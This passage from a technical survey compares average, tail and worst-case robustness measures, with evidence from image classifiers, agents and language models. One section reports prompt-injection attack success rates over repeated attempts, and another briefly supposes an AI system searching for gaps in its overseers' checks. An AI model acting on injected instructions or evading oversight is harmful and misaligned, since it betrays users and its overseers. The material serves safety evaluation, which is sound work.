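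$$\log\Pr[\text{score}>\psi]\approx a\psi+b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The highest score expected among $n$ queries is the one where the share equals $1/n$.

Every tenfold increase in queries then multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose this probability is $10^{-6}$ in a sample of 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ in a sample of 1,000, so that the size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by another third to 2.67 at 10,000 queries, and again to 1.78 at 100,000, which gives probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. A small test can therefore be used to predict that some queries will fail regularly in use, even if every query in the test almost never fails.

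They tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 substances. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast is off by a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve |
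|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one unwanted answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. They report 86% for misuse forecasts that extrapolate from 900 queries to 90,000. An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is hard to reconcile with the 72% figure unless the misses were very large. If both numbers describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve, so its errors were more often cautious overestimates.

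Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a single run of the model gives that number. A model can express the same information in many other ways, so the real risk is higher. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of 1.5 (0.17 in base-10 log units). The method correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

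The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test any distribution shift, and they point out that attackers may adapt. The largest extrapolation they could check was about three orders of magnitude, while popular systems receive billions of queries a day.

Angell and colleagues ran a similar forecast with their own estimates, and it was accurate on queries outside the sample. But they split their 7,725 reworded requests at random, using 30% for the forecast and 70% to check it. Each original request had 25 rewordings, so practically every rewording in the second group had others of the same request in the first. The result therefore shows only that the forecast carries over to new wordings of known requests.

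### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

Someone trying to get past a safeguard can keep trying, and Jones and colleagues cite work in which the share of successes grew predictably with the number of randomised attempts. Some developers now report success rates over repeated attempts in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. These figures usually cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read.

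Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) gives attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score, and neither Google nor Meta shows how the success rate rises with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat also gives results for Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through its graphical interface.

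The 2026 card for Opus 5 uses a newer benchmark and attempt counts of 1 and 15. The Japanese news site TechFeed gives the figures for both Opus models and reports that the new benchmark replaced the old one because Claude models had almost reached the old one's limit. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column below shows what the worst-of-$k$ formula would give if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

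| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

Every measured rate is below the rate expected if attempts were independent, which suggests that the chance of success varies between cases, as it did between rotated images. The Opus 4.5 results fit well with a very simple model in which each attempt succeeds with probability 7.5% in 63% of the cases and never in the rest. This model gives success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

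On that reading, further attempts would almost never succeed. But the remaining cases might each have a success rate of one in 10,000 per attempt, in which case few would break within 100 attempts but most would within 20,000. Attempts on the same case may also not be independent, for example if an attacker keeps trying variations of one idea.

The formula is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the risk from many attempts. It overstates that risk, while the single-attempt rate understates it, by a factor of 13 for Opus 4.5. The setting matters at least as much as the number of attempts. None of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but 200 attempts were enough to break through 78.6% of the time in the graphical interface.

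### What a clean record can certify

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios where Opus 5 acted as a browser agent, a program that uses websites on its own. By the $3/n$ rule, the failure rate is at most about 2.3% at 95% confidence, but only for scenarios drawn the same way as the test ones.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) tries to certify, with fewer trials, that an agent acting in many steps rarely causes harm. It uses milestones that a run must pass before it can end in harm, much as multilevel splitting uses levels. Suppose a run must pass three milestones in order, and the agent has at most a 1% chance of passing each one once it has reached the one before. The probability of harm is then at most one in a million. About 410 trials at each milestone, with no passes, would support all three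 limits together at 95% confidence. That is about 1,230 trials in total, compared with the three million that plain sampling would need.

The saving in trials depends on starting the agent at a milestone in a state that real runs would reach. If the tester's starting states are easier than the real ones, the three limits and their product are too low. The certificates in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* likewise hold only under a stated model of how the steps restart and conditions that keep the real risk below the modelled risk. For risks that are rare throughout, the paper shows that the test that needs the fewest trials in the long run divides them equally among the milestones that still carry risk.

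## When is the average, the tail or the worst case the right thing to measure?

A tester who has shown that a system fails at most once in a million uses still has to decide whether that is good enough. The answer depends on how often people use the system, how much damage a failure does, and whether anyone is trying to cause one.

### Failures that nobody chooses

The reliability argument concerns unintended perturbations, such as sensor noise. It builds on Webb and colleagues' view that most applications can accept some risk. Mangal and colleagues add that a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable when nobody is malicious. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) treats worst-case robustness as the measure for security and failure probability as the measure for safety.

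Safety engineers already use such probabilities. They state the probability of failure per demand for a system that acts only when triggered, such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown, and failures per unit of time for one that runs continuously, such as flight control software. It is easy to convert between the two. A network that labels ten camera frames a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so an error rate of one in a million per frame means about one error every 28 hours.

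Suppose a service has $N$ uses a day, and each fails with probability $\bar p$. The expected number of failures is $N\bar p$. With ten million uses and a failure rate of one in a million, that is ten a day, or 3,650 a year. If each failure costs $c$ and the operator can accept an average loss of $B$ a day, the tolerable rate is

$$\bar p\le\frac{B}{Nc}.$$

If a program sorts 10 million holiday photographs a day, ten failures a day may be fine. If a failure could kill somebody, and the operator wants at most one a year at the same volume, the failure rate has to be below about 2.7 in 10 billion. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this by plain sampling would take about 11 billion draws without an error. Papers on image networks often test at a tolerance of 1%, which would allow up to 100,000 failures a day even if every input passed the test.

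The rate $\bar p$ is an average over all inputs and perturbations, so it measures average-case robustness. The reliability argument therefore supports using the average rather than a quantile or CVaR when all failures are equally bad and only their total matters.

Quantile accuracy doesn't determine the average failure rate. Robey and colleagues measured a quantile accuracy of 79.17% at a tolerance of 1% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which is compatible with any average failure rate from 0.2% to 21.6%. The measured rate was 8.7%, and more than half of it probably came from images that the network mislabels without perturbation.

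### Repeated exposure

Quantiles are useful when the same input recurs often and it matters who bears the failures. Suppose a car passes one stop sign 730 times a year, in light and weather that vary independently from one pass to the next. The chance of missing the sign at least once a year stays below 1% only if the local failure probability is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Quantile accuracy at that tolerance is the share of signs for which the car meets this standard. At a tolerance of 1%, a sign could pass the test even though the car misses it about seven times a year.

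Failures can also vary in severity. An operator who can absorb any single loss only needs the mean loss, but CVaR is more suitable if one large loss could be ruinous. Webb and colleagues instead suggest accounting for severity by choosing a perturbation distribution that gives more weight to the most damaging failures. The result then no longer measures how often failures occur in use.

### When failures are not independent

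Correlation between failures doesn't change their expected number, but it changes when they happen. Suppose ten failures are expected a day among ten million uses. If the failures are independent, a day with more than 25 comes about once in 150 years. If they have a common cause, such as a faulty software update, a whole year's 3,650 could happen on one day. An operator who can deal with 25 failures a day but not 3,650 needs a tail measure of failures per day, which tests on single images don't provide.

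Common causes also make backups less useful. If two networks each miss one sign in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same sign one time in a million. If the second network misses half of the signs the first one misses, both miss one in 2,000, 500 times as many. Zhao says a reliability model has to account for such dependencies, and that nobody yet has a rigorous method for turning a network's failure probability into a claim about a whole system.

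Some conditions that cause errors persist from one input to the next. Suppose a car has 20 camera frames in which to recognise a sign, and the network misses the sign in 10% of frames. The chance of missing it in all 20 would be $10^{-20}$ if the misses were independent, but it is 10% if they come from glare that lasts for the whole approach.

A scratched lens perturbs every picture a camera takes in much the same way, so some cameras may be nearly useless even though the average accuracy over all cameras is high. Here it makes sense to reverse the usual order of the calculation by first measuring accuracy over many images for each lens condition, then looking at the worst few per cent of conditions, much as Maia Polo and colleagues did with prompt templates.

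The effect of retries depends on why the system fails and what the user wants. Suppose a phone fails to recognise its owner's face 5% of the time and allows three tries. If the failures are independent, all three tries will fail once in 8,000 times, but if the cause is a new pair of glasses, all three may fail together. Extra tries also help a user who wants a result that the system should refuse. At a success rate of one in a million per try, an even chance of at least one success takes about 693,000 tries, which few people would make by hand but a program could. After one success, the user can repeat or publish the input that worked, so later uses are no longer random draws. If 1,000 people copy it, they cause 1,000 failures on top of the ten that the calculation predicts.

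### An attacker who can search

The security argument for measuring the worst case is that an attacker with access to the gradient can search for errors instead of relying on random perturbations to find them. Any region of errors within the attacker's reach therefore counts as a failure, however small it is. Uesato and colleagues apply this to testing, arguing that a score under a fixed attack is relevant only to the extent that the attack finds the errors that exist.

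Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, take security seriously but argue that the standard worst-case test does not measure it. That test gives the attacker a random image and allows only small changes to its pixels. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would have to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example.

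Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but the audience will put up with cropping or a large border. Spammers can make an image from scratch, as long as it still carries the advertisement. Malware has to keep working, but attackers can rewrite its code in many ways. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over without knowing any machine learning, and the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

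An attacker may only need to submit unmodified inputs and wait for a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this attack more likely to succeed. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, adversarial training raised the clean error from 5.6% to 15.6%, so the attack would succeed almost three times as often.

In one experiment, Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken within its per-pixel limit. They ignored the limit and required only that the digit stay readable. An attack that changed only the background reduced accuracy to zero. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random position and angle, without access to the network's weights. It needed a median of six tries to fool the network, which would correspond to a failure probability of about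 11% per try if all images were equally vulnerable. A few random tries from a realistic set of changes thus revealed a weakness that worst-case testing over an unrealistic set had missed. In this example, the choice of perturbation set mattered more than the choice between average, tail and maximum.

A system's designers can also limit how many tries an attacker gets. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban a user after the first attempt to upload a prohibited picture. A worst-of-$k$ test approximates an attacker who can't see inside the network and has only a few tries, where $k$ is the number of tries the site allows.

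### Does the volume of errors matter?

Gilmer and colleagues disagree about whether the volume of errors matters for security. Their main text says that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should intuitively be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, argues in a separate subsection that volume is irrelevant in most cases. He gives more weight to whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. His example is the attack that takes a single gradient step. It produces only one perturbation per image, which has no volume, yet it fools most undefended networks with very high probability.

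The link that Ford and colleagues found between errors under noise and errors under attack partly supports the other side, since reducing one kind of error should help reduce the other. But the benefit against attackers is small. In the linear model, cutting the failure probability from 1% to one in a billion makes the decision boundary only 2.6 times as far from the image. Gilmer and colleagues also cite an artificial data set on which an attacker reliably found errors even though the network's test error was below $10^{-8}$.

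So Goodfellow seems right about attackers who can follow the gradient, but the volume still matters for attackers who try perturbations at random. The same distinction applies to *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022), which criticises worst-case accuracy for favouring defences that fully protect some inputs over defences that partly protect all of them. The paper proposes estimating the number of harmful perturbations. That count is useful for measuring robustness to random changes and crude attackers, but much less useful when an attacker can find the few harmful ones that remain.

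### How often is an attacker present?

Goodfellow considers it too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. Suppose that a defence costs $a$ percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains $b$ points on attacked ones. If all errors cost the same, the defence is worth using when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

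Goodfellow's example compares an undefended network with two defended ones. One defence is better than none only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. The other, training on PGD attacks, is never the best of the three options.

The same calculation works for Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. The ordinary network was 7.2 points more accurate than the adversarially trained one under random perturbations and 45.8 points less accurate under PGD. Adversarial training is therefore better if more than 13.5% of inputs come from an attacker, or more than 1.5% if an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one. These thresholds would rise if a stronger attack did more damage to the adversarially trained network. An easily fooled network may also attract more attacks, which would raise the share of inputs that come from an attacker.

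### Planning for the worst without an attacker

A worst-case test can be useful even when no one is attacking the system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. Such a failure can still matter, because a system used ten million times a day would hit it about every 100 days. If a powerful attack can't make the system fail, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either.

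Worst-case testing only works if the perturbation set includes what happens in use and the attack is strong. Gradient attacks on rotated images were not strong enough. Most image networks fail under attack, but this doesn't show whether a harmful perturbation will occur once a day or once in a million years.

People also plan for the worst case for reasons that have little to do with attackers or rare errors, and an intermediate measure can satisfy some of those reasons.

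- There may be many unlikely ways to fail. A hundred independent risks of 1% each give a 63% chance that at least one of them happens. Adding up failure probabilities deals with this, provided that nobody has overlooked a risk.
- Most of the possibilities may be bad. A small random sample will then reveal the problem, and the average is enough.
- A designer may want a solution that works under any conditions. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that survives this assumption also works in easier cases. Measures that depend on an assumed perturbation distribution can't offer this.
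- Someone who expects a system to do well may want to work on the cases that turn out worse than expected. CVaR is a natural choice here, because it averages over those cases.

The difference between a hostile search and bad luck also matters in training AI systems. A system that worked against its overseers would look for any gap in their checks, so closing most of the gaps might achieve little. The training process doesn't search for harmful systems, so the risk of getting one that passes the checks depends on what share of the systems it might produce are like that, not just on whether any exist.

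Wang and colleagues also mention a scientific reason to measure the worst case. If the goal is a network that recognises things as people do, it should withstand every change that leaves the meaning intact, however unlikely.

| Situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Random, independent failures of equal cost | Average failure rate, multiplied by the number of uses |
| The same inputs recur, and each needs its own guarantee | Quantile accuracy, with the tolerance based on the number of repetitions |
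| A single large loss could be ruinous | CVaR of the cost |
| A condition persists over many inputs | Accuracy under each condition, then the worst few per cent of conditions |
| Someone has a limited number of blind tries | Worst-of-$k$, with $k$ equal to the number of tries allowed |
| An attacker can search with gradients or many queries | Worst-case accuracy over the changes that the attacker can really make |

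## Do intermediate measures predict failures in deployment better than the extremes?

The evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments below scores the same models on the average case, several tolerances and the worst case, and then checks which score best matches the models' failures in deployment. The experiments do show why a robustness score may predict these failures poorly. Clean accuracy may already account for the differences between models, the test may use the wrong perturbations, or the score may depend on failures that are much rarer or much more common than the ones that matter.

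### What a direct test needs

A direct test would start with many models trained in different ways for the same task. Before release, testers would measure each model's clean accuracy, average-case accuracy, quantile accuracy at several tolerances, CVaR and worst-case accuracy. All the robustness measures would have to use the same perturbation set, and all except worst-case accuracy would also have to use the same distribution over it. Otherwise testers couldn't tell whether a measure predicted failures well because of how it combines losses or because of which perturbations it includes.

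The testers would then count each model's failures on inputs from use. Suppose $F_i$ is the failure rate of model $i$ in use, $C_i$ its clean accuracy and $M_i$ its score on the measure under study. A simple way to hold clean accuracy fixed is to fit

$$\mathrm{logit}(F_i)=a+b\,\mathrm{logit}(C_i)+c\,M_i,\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and compare it with the same fit without $M_i$. The measure is useful if it improves the predictions for models outside the fit. It is best to leave out whole training methods at a time, because two networks that differ only in a setting or two hardly count as separate evidence.

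Without a correction for accuracy on unperturbed images, nearly any robustness measure would seem to predict failures in deployment. Most robustness scores count an image as a failure if the model mislabels it even without perturbation. A more accurate model therefore gets a better score and also fails less in deployment, whether or not it resists perturbations better.

The test also needs a lot of labelled data. To distinguish a failure rate of 1.0% from one of 1.1% by two standard errors takes about 83,000 inputs per model if the models' errors are independent. For rates of 1.0 and 1.1 in 10,000, it takes about 8.4 million. (Models tend to fail on the same inputs, which lowers these numbers.)

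The 229 networks in *PRBench* could be used to study this question. But Zhang and colleagues tested them on standard image collections with artificial perturbations, so the benchmark has no data on failures in deployment.

The test can show which measure predicts failures better only if the measures rank models with similar clean accuracy differently. Leavitt and Morcos give some reason to expect that they will. Some of their networks did better on corrupted images but were easier to attack, and the gain on corrupted images remained after correcting for clean accuracy. They had no natural data to show which of the two scores better predicted failures in deployment.

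### What clean accuracy already explains

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 78 had ordinary training and 86 used a method meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation. The conditions included artificial changes, such as blur and attacks, and natural distribution shifts, meaning new, unaltered photographs or video frames.

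To separate robustness from accuracy, they first worked out how ordinary models do after a shift. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be model $f$'s accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. They fitted a line to the ordinary models, with both accuracies on the logit scale, which gives the expected shifted accuracy $\beta(x)$ for a standard accuracy of $x$. The effective robustness of a model is then

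$$e(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under the shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate afterward. But if ordinary models typically fall from 80% to 70% and from 90% to 81%, the first model has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −5.

The line fits very well. Clean accuracy explains nearly all the variation in accuracy between ordinary models on ImageNetV2, a test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure ($r^2=1.00$ after rounding). It explains 95% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 95% and 83% on single frames from two video collections. The main exceptions among the more accurate models had trained on far more data and were only 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line. This leaves little for any robustness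 measure to predict, whether average, intermediate or worst-case.

The exceptions are larger for some other shifts. On ImageNet-R, which contains sculptures, paintings and other renditions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points more accurate than the comparable model without adversarial training.

The second comparison matters when choosing a model. Taori and colleagues call it relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus that of the same model without the robustness method. On one set of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 percentage points of effective robustness, but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 models averaged −8.5 points. On average, they did better than ordinary models with equally low clean accuracy, but worse than the ordinary models they would have replaced.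 A measure that predicts effective robustness well could therefore still favour a model that fails more often.

The method of collecting deployment data can also distort the comparison. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one ResNet-50 model misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 do hardly better than chance on it. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A company's log of its current model's failures would have the same flaw, because it would omit images that only the other candidate models misclassify.

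### The wrong perturbations

Taori and colleagues also checked whether artificial tests predict effective robustness on natural photographs. They used two scores, the average accuracy over many kinds of corruption and the average accuracy drop under PGD attacks of several small sizes. Among models not trained in the standard way, the correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for the corruption score and −0.05 for the attack score. The corruption score explains about 6% of the variation in effective robustness, and the attack score explains almost none.

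This does not establish that both extremes fail or that an intermediate measure would do better. A quantile over blurred and noisy images would still measure robustness to blur and noise, while the photographs in ImageNetV2 differ from the originals in subtler ways that nobody has written down as a perturbation set. The two scores also use different perturbations, so comparing them cannot show whether averaging or maximising predicts better. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied so little that chance differences may have hidden part of any real correlation.

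Some individual tests did better than these aggregate scores, although none was a consistent predictor. Robustness to attacks correlated most with consistency across neighbouring video frames, which is plausible because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as an attacked image does from its original. Scores on the brightness and Gaussian blur tests correlated more with accuracy on new photographs. However, models trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs, so a developer could improve the test score without reducing failures.

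An artificial test is more likely to predict failures in deployment when its perturbations match the real ones. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) cites a case in which robustness to artificial blur also helped with naturally blurred photographs.

Their own experiments show how close the match may have to be. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 and measured its loss at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose in both directions, so the network did worse with weaker noise than with the noise it had trained on. In thousands of dimensions, Gaussian noise of a given strength nearly always has about the same length, so training on it doesn't constrain how the network handles shorter perturbations. An average-case test at 0.05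 would overstate this network's robustness to milder noise. Adding noise to only half of the training images largely fixed the problem. The result without this change is a counterexample to Wang, Webb and Rainforth's finding that robustness to one noise distribution carries over well to others.

The choice of noise also changes the estimated failure rate of a single network. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, the rate ranged from 0.3% under uniform noise of up to 4/255 to 24% under the learned distribution at 16/255. Wang and colleagues note that an assessor should justify the distribution with evidence from the intended application, but often cannot.

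Software engineers have a name for part of the missing evidence. An operational profile gives the probabilities with which different inputs will occur in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) proposes a model that combines such a profile with robustness tests, which it presents as the first of its kind for deep learning classifiers. In a model like this, one can divide the possible inputs into small cells $c$ and add up

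$$\bar p=\sum_c \Pr(c)\,p_c,$$

where $\Pr(c)$ is the probability that an input in use falls in the cell and $p_c$ is the chance of failure there.

The mix of inputs in deployment can matter as much as the robustness test. Suppose a network errs on 1% of perturbed night photographs and 0.01% of perturbed day photographs. If 5% of the test photographs are taken at night, the average failure rate is about 0.06%. If 40% of the photographs in deployment are taken at night, the rate is 0.41%, almost seven times as high. A stricter tolerance or a stronger attack would not correct this underestimate, because it comes from giving night photographs too little weight in the average.

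Testers could also use the profile to decide where to look for failures. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that testers waste effort on adversarial examples that are unrealistic or very rare in use. They propose looking for "operational" examples, which are relatively likely to occur. The idea is reasonable, but the paper gives only an initial design and a research plan. Researchers still need to show that fixing these examples reduces failures in use more than fixing others does.

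### The wrong part of the tail

Video provides natural perturbations, because the frames just before and after a picture show nearly the same scene. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, together with up to ten frames on either side, which is about 0.3 seconds each way. Four experts compared the frames and discarded any with a wrong label or a clear change in the scene. A model then had to label every remaining frame correctly:

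$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{pm-}k}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{b\in\mathcal N_k(a_i)}L\big(f(b),y_i\big).$$

Here $a_i$ is the chosen frame of video $i$, $\mathcal N_k(a_i)$ contains the similar frames up to $k$ places away, and $L$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With $k=10$, this is a worst-of-20 test in which the perturbations are recorded by a camera rather than computed from a formula. The table gives results for one of the paper's two collections, which has 1,109 videos. The last column is the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy on the chosen frame.

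| Model | Chosen frame | Worst frame | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 67.5% | 52.5% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, noise augmentation | 68.8% | 53.2% | 23% |
| ResNet-50, further training on video | 80.8% | 65.7% | 19% |
| ResNet-152, further training on video | 84.8% | 70.2% | 17% |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarial training | 54.3% | 40.8% | 25% |

(The paper prints a drop of 12.4 points for the adversarially trained network, which does not match its two accuracies. With that drop, the share would be 23%.)

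Failures are far from independent between frames. If the ordinary ResNet-50 had an independent 67.5% chance of being right on each frame, it would get all 20 frames right less than 0.1% of the time. The measured figure is 52.5%, so it errs repeatedly on some videos and never on others.

Accuracy falls much less when it is averaged over frames than when it is measured on the worst frame. Shankar and colleagues cite an earlier study that averaged over nearby frames from YouTube videos, in which the best classifiers lost about 3% accuracy. Their own best model lost 8.2 points on the worst frame in videos from the same source, even though they had removed the frames that changed most. If a program acts on every frame, the average badly understates how often it will err. A program that combines the labels of several frames would be less affected by one bad frame.

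This supports using a tail measure to estimate how many videos will cause errors, but gives less support for using one to choose between models. Across the 45 classifiers, accuracy on the worst frame was roughly a linear function of accuracy on the chosen frame, so clean accuracy would have ranked most of them correctly. The adversarially trained network did about three points better than expected from its clean accuracy. That agrees with the correlation Taori and colleagues found on these videos, where the target is itself a worst case over small changes. The worst-case score may have predicted well there because it measures the right part of the tail, or only because its perturbations are about the right size.

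Kireev and colleagues provide a clearer example of a worst-case test that is too strict. They trained ResNet-18 networks against attacks of different sizes and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Accuracy was 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% with adversarial training at 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. A worst-case test at 8/255 would almost certainly have ranked the network trained at 8/255 first, although it was the least accurate of the three on these corruptions.

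Training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 93.3%, so the gain from this moderate requirement must come from something that clean accuracy doesn't measure. In the linear model, a smaller worst-case radius has the same effect as a tolerance at a larger one, so training at 1/255 is a kind of intermediate measure. The equivalent tolerance is very strict: if the weights point in a random direction, full protection at 1/255 corresponds to a failure probability below one in $10^{21}$ under uniform noise of up to 8/255. The usual test tolerance of 1% corresponds to a radius of only a quarter of 1/255. If the linear model is even roughly right, the best requirement for these corruptions lies between the extremes but is much stricter than the tolerances researchers usually report.

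The corruptions are artificial, so the experiment relates one synthetic test to another and doesn't show how either relates to failures in use. An average-case method also did best, although it had an advantage because the corruptions include Gaussian noise. Training with noise on half of the images reached 85.0% on the corruptions, higher than 1/255 training and the best adversarial training in the comparison, which limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation and reached 83.4%. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, the two kinds of adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 47.7% and 48.4%. Someone who didn't know the corruptions in advance also wouldn't know which radius to choose.

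### Searching for failures and then counting them

Both extremes can fail to rank reliable systems. If failures are rare, most systems pass every random test, while an attack may find a failure in every one. One solution is to search for failures as an attacker would, then weight each by how often it would occur naturally.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this with agents, programs that choose a series of actions. One agent drove a car on a simulated race track, and another had to keep a simulated human figure standing. Each run began from a random condition $x$, which was the shape of the track for the first agent and the starting pose for the second. Hitting a wall or falling over counted as a failure.

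They trained a network to predict $f(x)$, the chance that a run starting from $x$ would fail. This is a local failure probability in which the randomness comes from the run. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned mainly from earlier, weaker versions of the same agents. The tester then uses importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues did for harmful answers, and draws starting conditions from

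$$q(x)\propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the natural probability of a starting condition. With the square root, a condition with a 1% chance of failure is drawn a tenth as often, relative to its natural frequency, as one that always fails. This choice gives the most precise estimate if $f$ is correct. If $f$ is wrong, the estimate is still right on average, provided that $f$ is never zero where failures can happen, but it becomes noisier.

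The median standing agent failed about once in 110,000 runs. Testing it at random for 300,000 runs, slightly more than its whole training had used, would still leave a 6.5% chance of seeing no failure. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% reliability, random testing needed about 510,000 runs and the weighted search 15,000. For the driving agent, random testing needed 11,000 runs and the weighted search 750.

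They also compared 50 versions of the standing agent from different stages of training. In the random tests, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the tester had to choose among those 36 at random. The weighted search picked a version that was more than three times as reliable. A worst-case test that records only whether an agent can fail would probably have given all 50 the same result, since each is likely to fall from some starting pose.

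In this case, a score from a limited number of runs predicted how often an agent would fail later. But the score was an average failure rate, and the search only reduced the number of runs needed to estimate it, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a quantile or CVaR. The later runs also came from the same simulator with the same starting conditions. Forecasts of rare language-model behaviour similarly assume that later queries resemble the ones in the test. If training removes the old failures and creates new ones, a predictor that learned from weaker agents may direct the search to the wrong places. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate would then often be too low.

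Driving on public roads also requires predicting what other people will do. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated a self-driving car and five other vehicles on about two kilometres of a Californian motorway. The other drivers imitated traffic recorded on that road, while the researchers chose the distributions of the vehicles' starting positions and speeds. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to a collision fell below a threshold.

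They used the cross-entropy method to find such runs faster. The method simulates a batch of runs, picks the most dangerous 1%, shifts the distribution of traffic conditions towards them, and repeats. The final estimate again corrects for the shift. Under the shifted distribution, other vehicles tended to box the car in, and those behind it tended to drive faster. Sampling from this distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

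The weighted estimates do not always agree with those from plain sampling. For a car that steered by camera, with 50,000 runs for each method, the weighted estimates were lower at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the weighted method gave 190 dangerous runs per million and plain sampling gave 432, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The four thresholds share the same runs, so chance could have lowered all four estimates together. The search could also have missed some kinds of danger, which would make the estimates too low even with a small standard error.

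O'Kelly and colleagues compare their method with plain simulation, not with real crashes. They stress that the accident probability is meaningful only as far as the traffic model is accurate, and that recordings of human traffic don't show how people react to a self-driving car. The result also depends on how danger is defined: they measured the time to collision from the centre of the car, which makes a scrape along the side seem closer than a front or rear collision, so many of the most dangerous runs were sideswipes. Even with a poor traffic model, the search can find dangerous situations for engineers to fix.

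Real crashes are rare, which makes it hard to check robustness measures against them. O'Kelly and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and in some scenarios hundreds of billions, to clearly demonstrate its safety. A company would need similar mileage for many versions of its software to compare how well several measures predict crashes.
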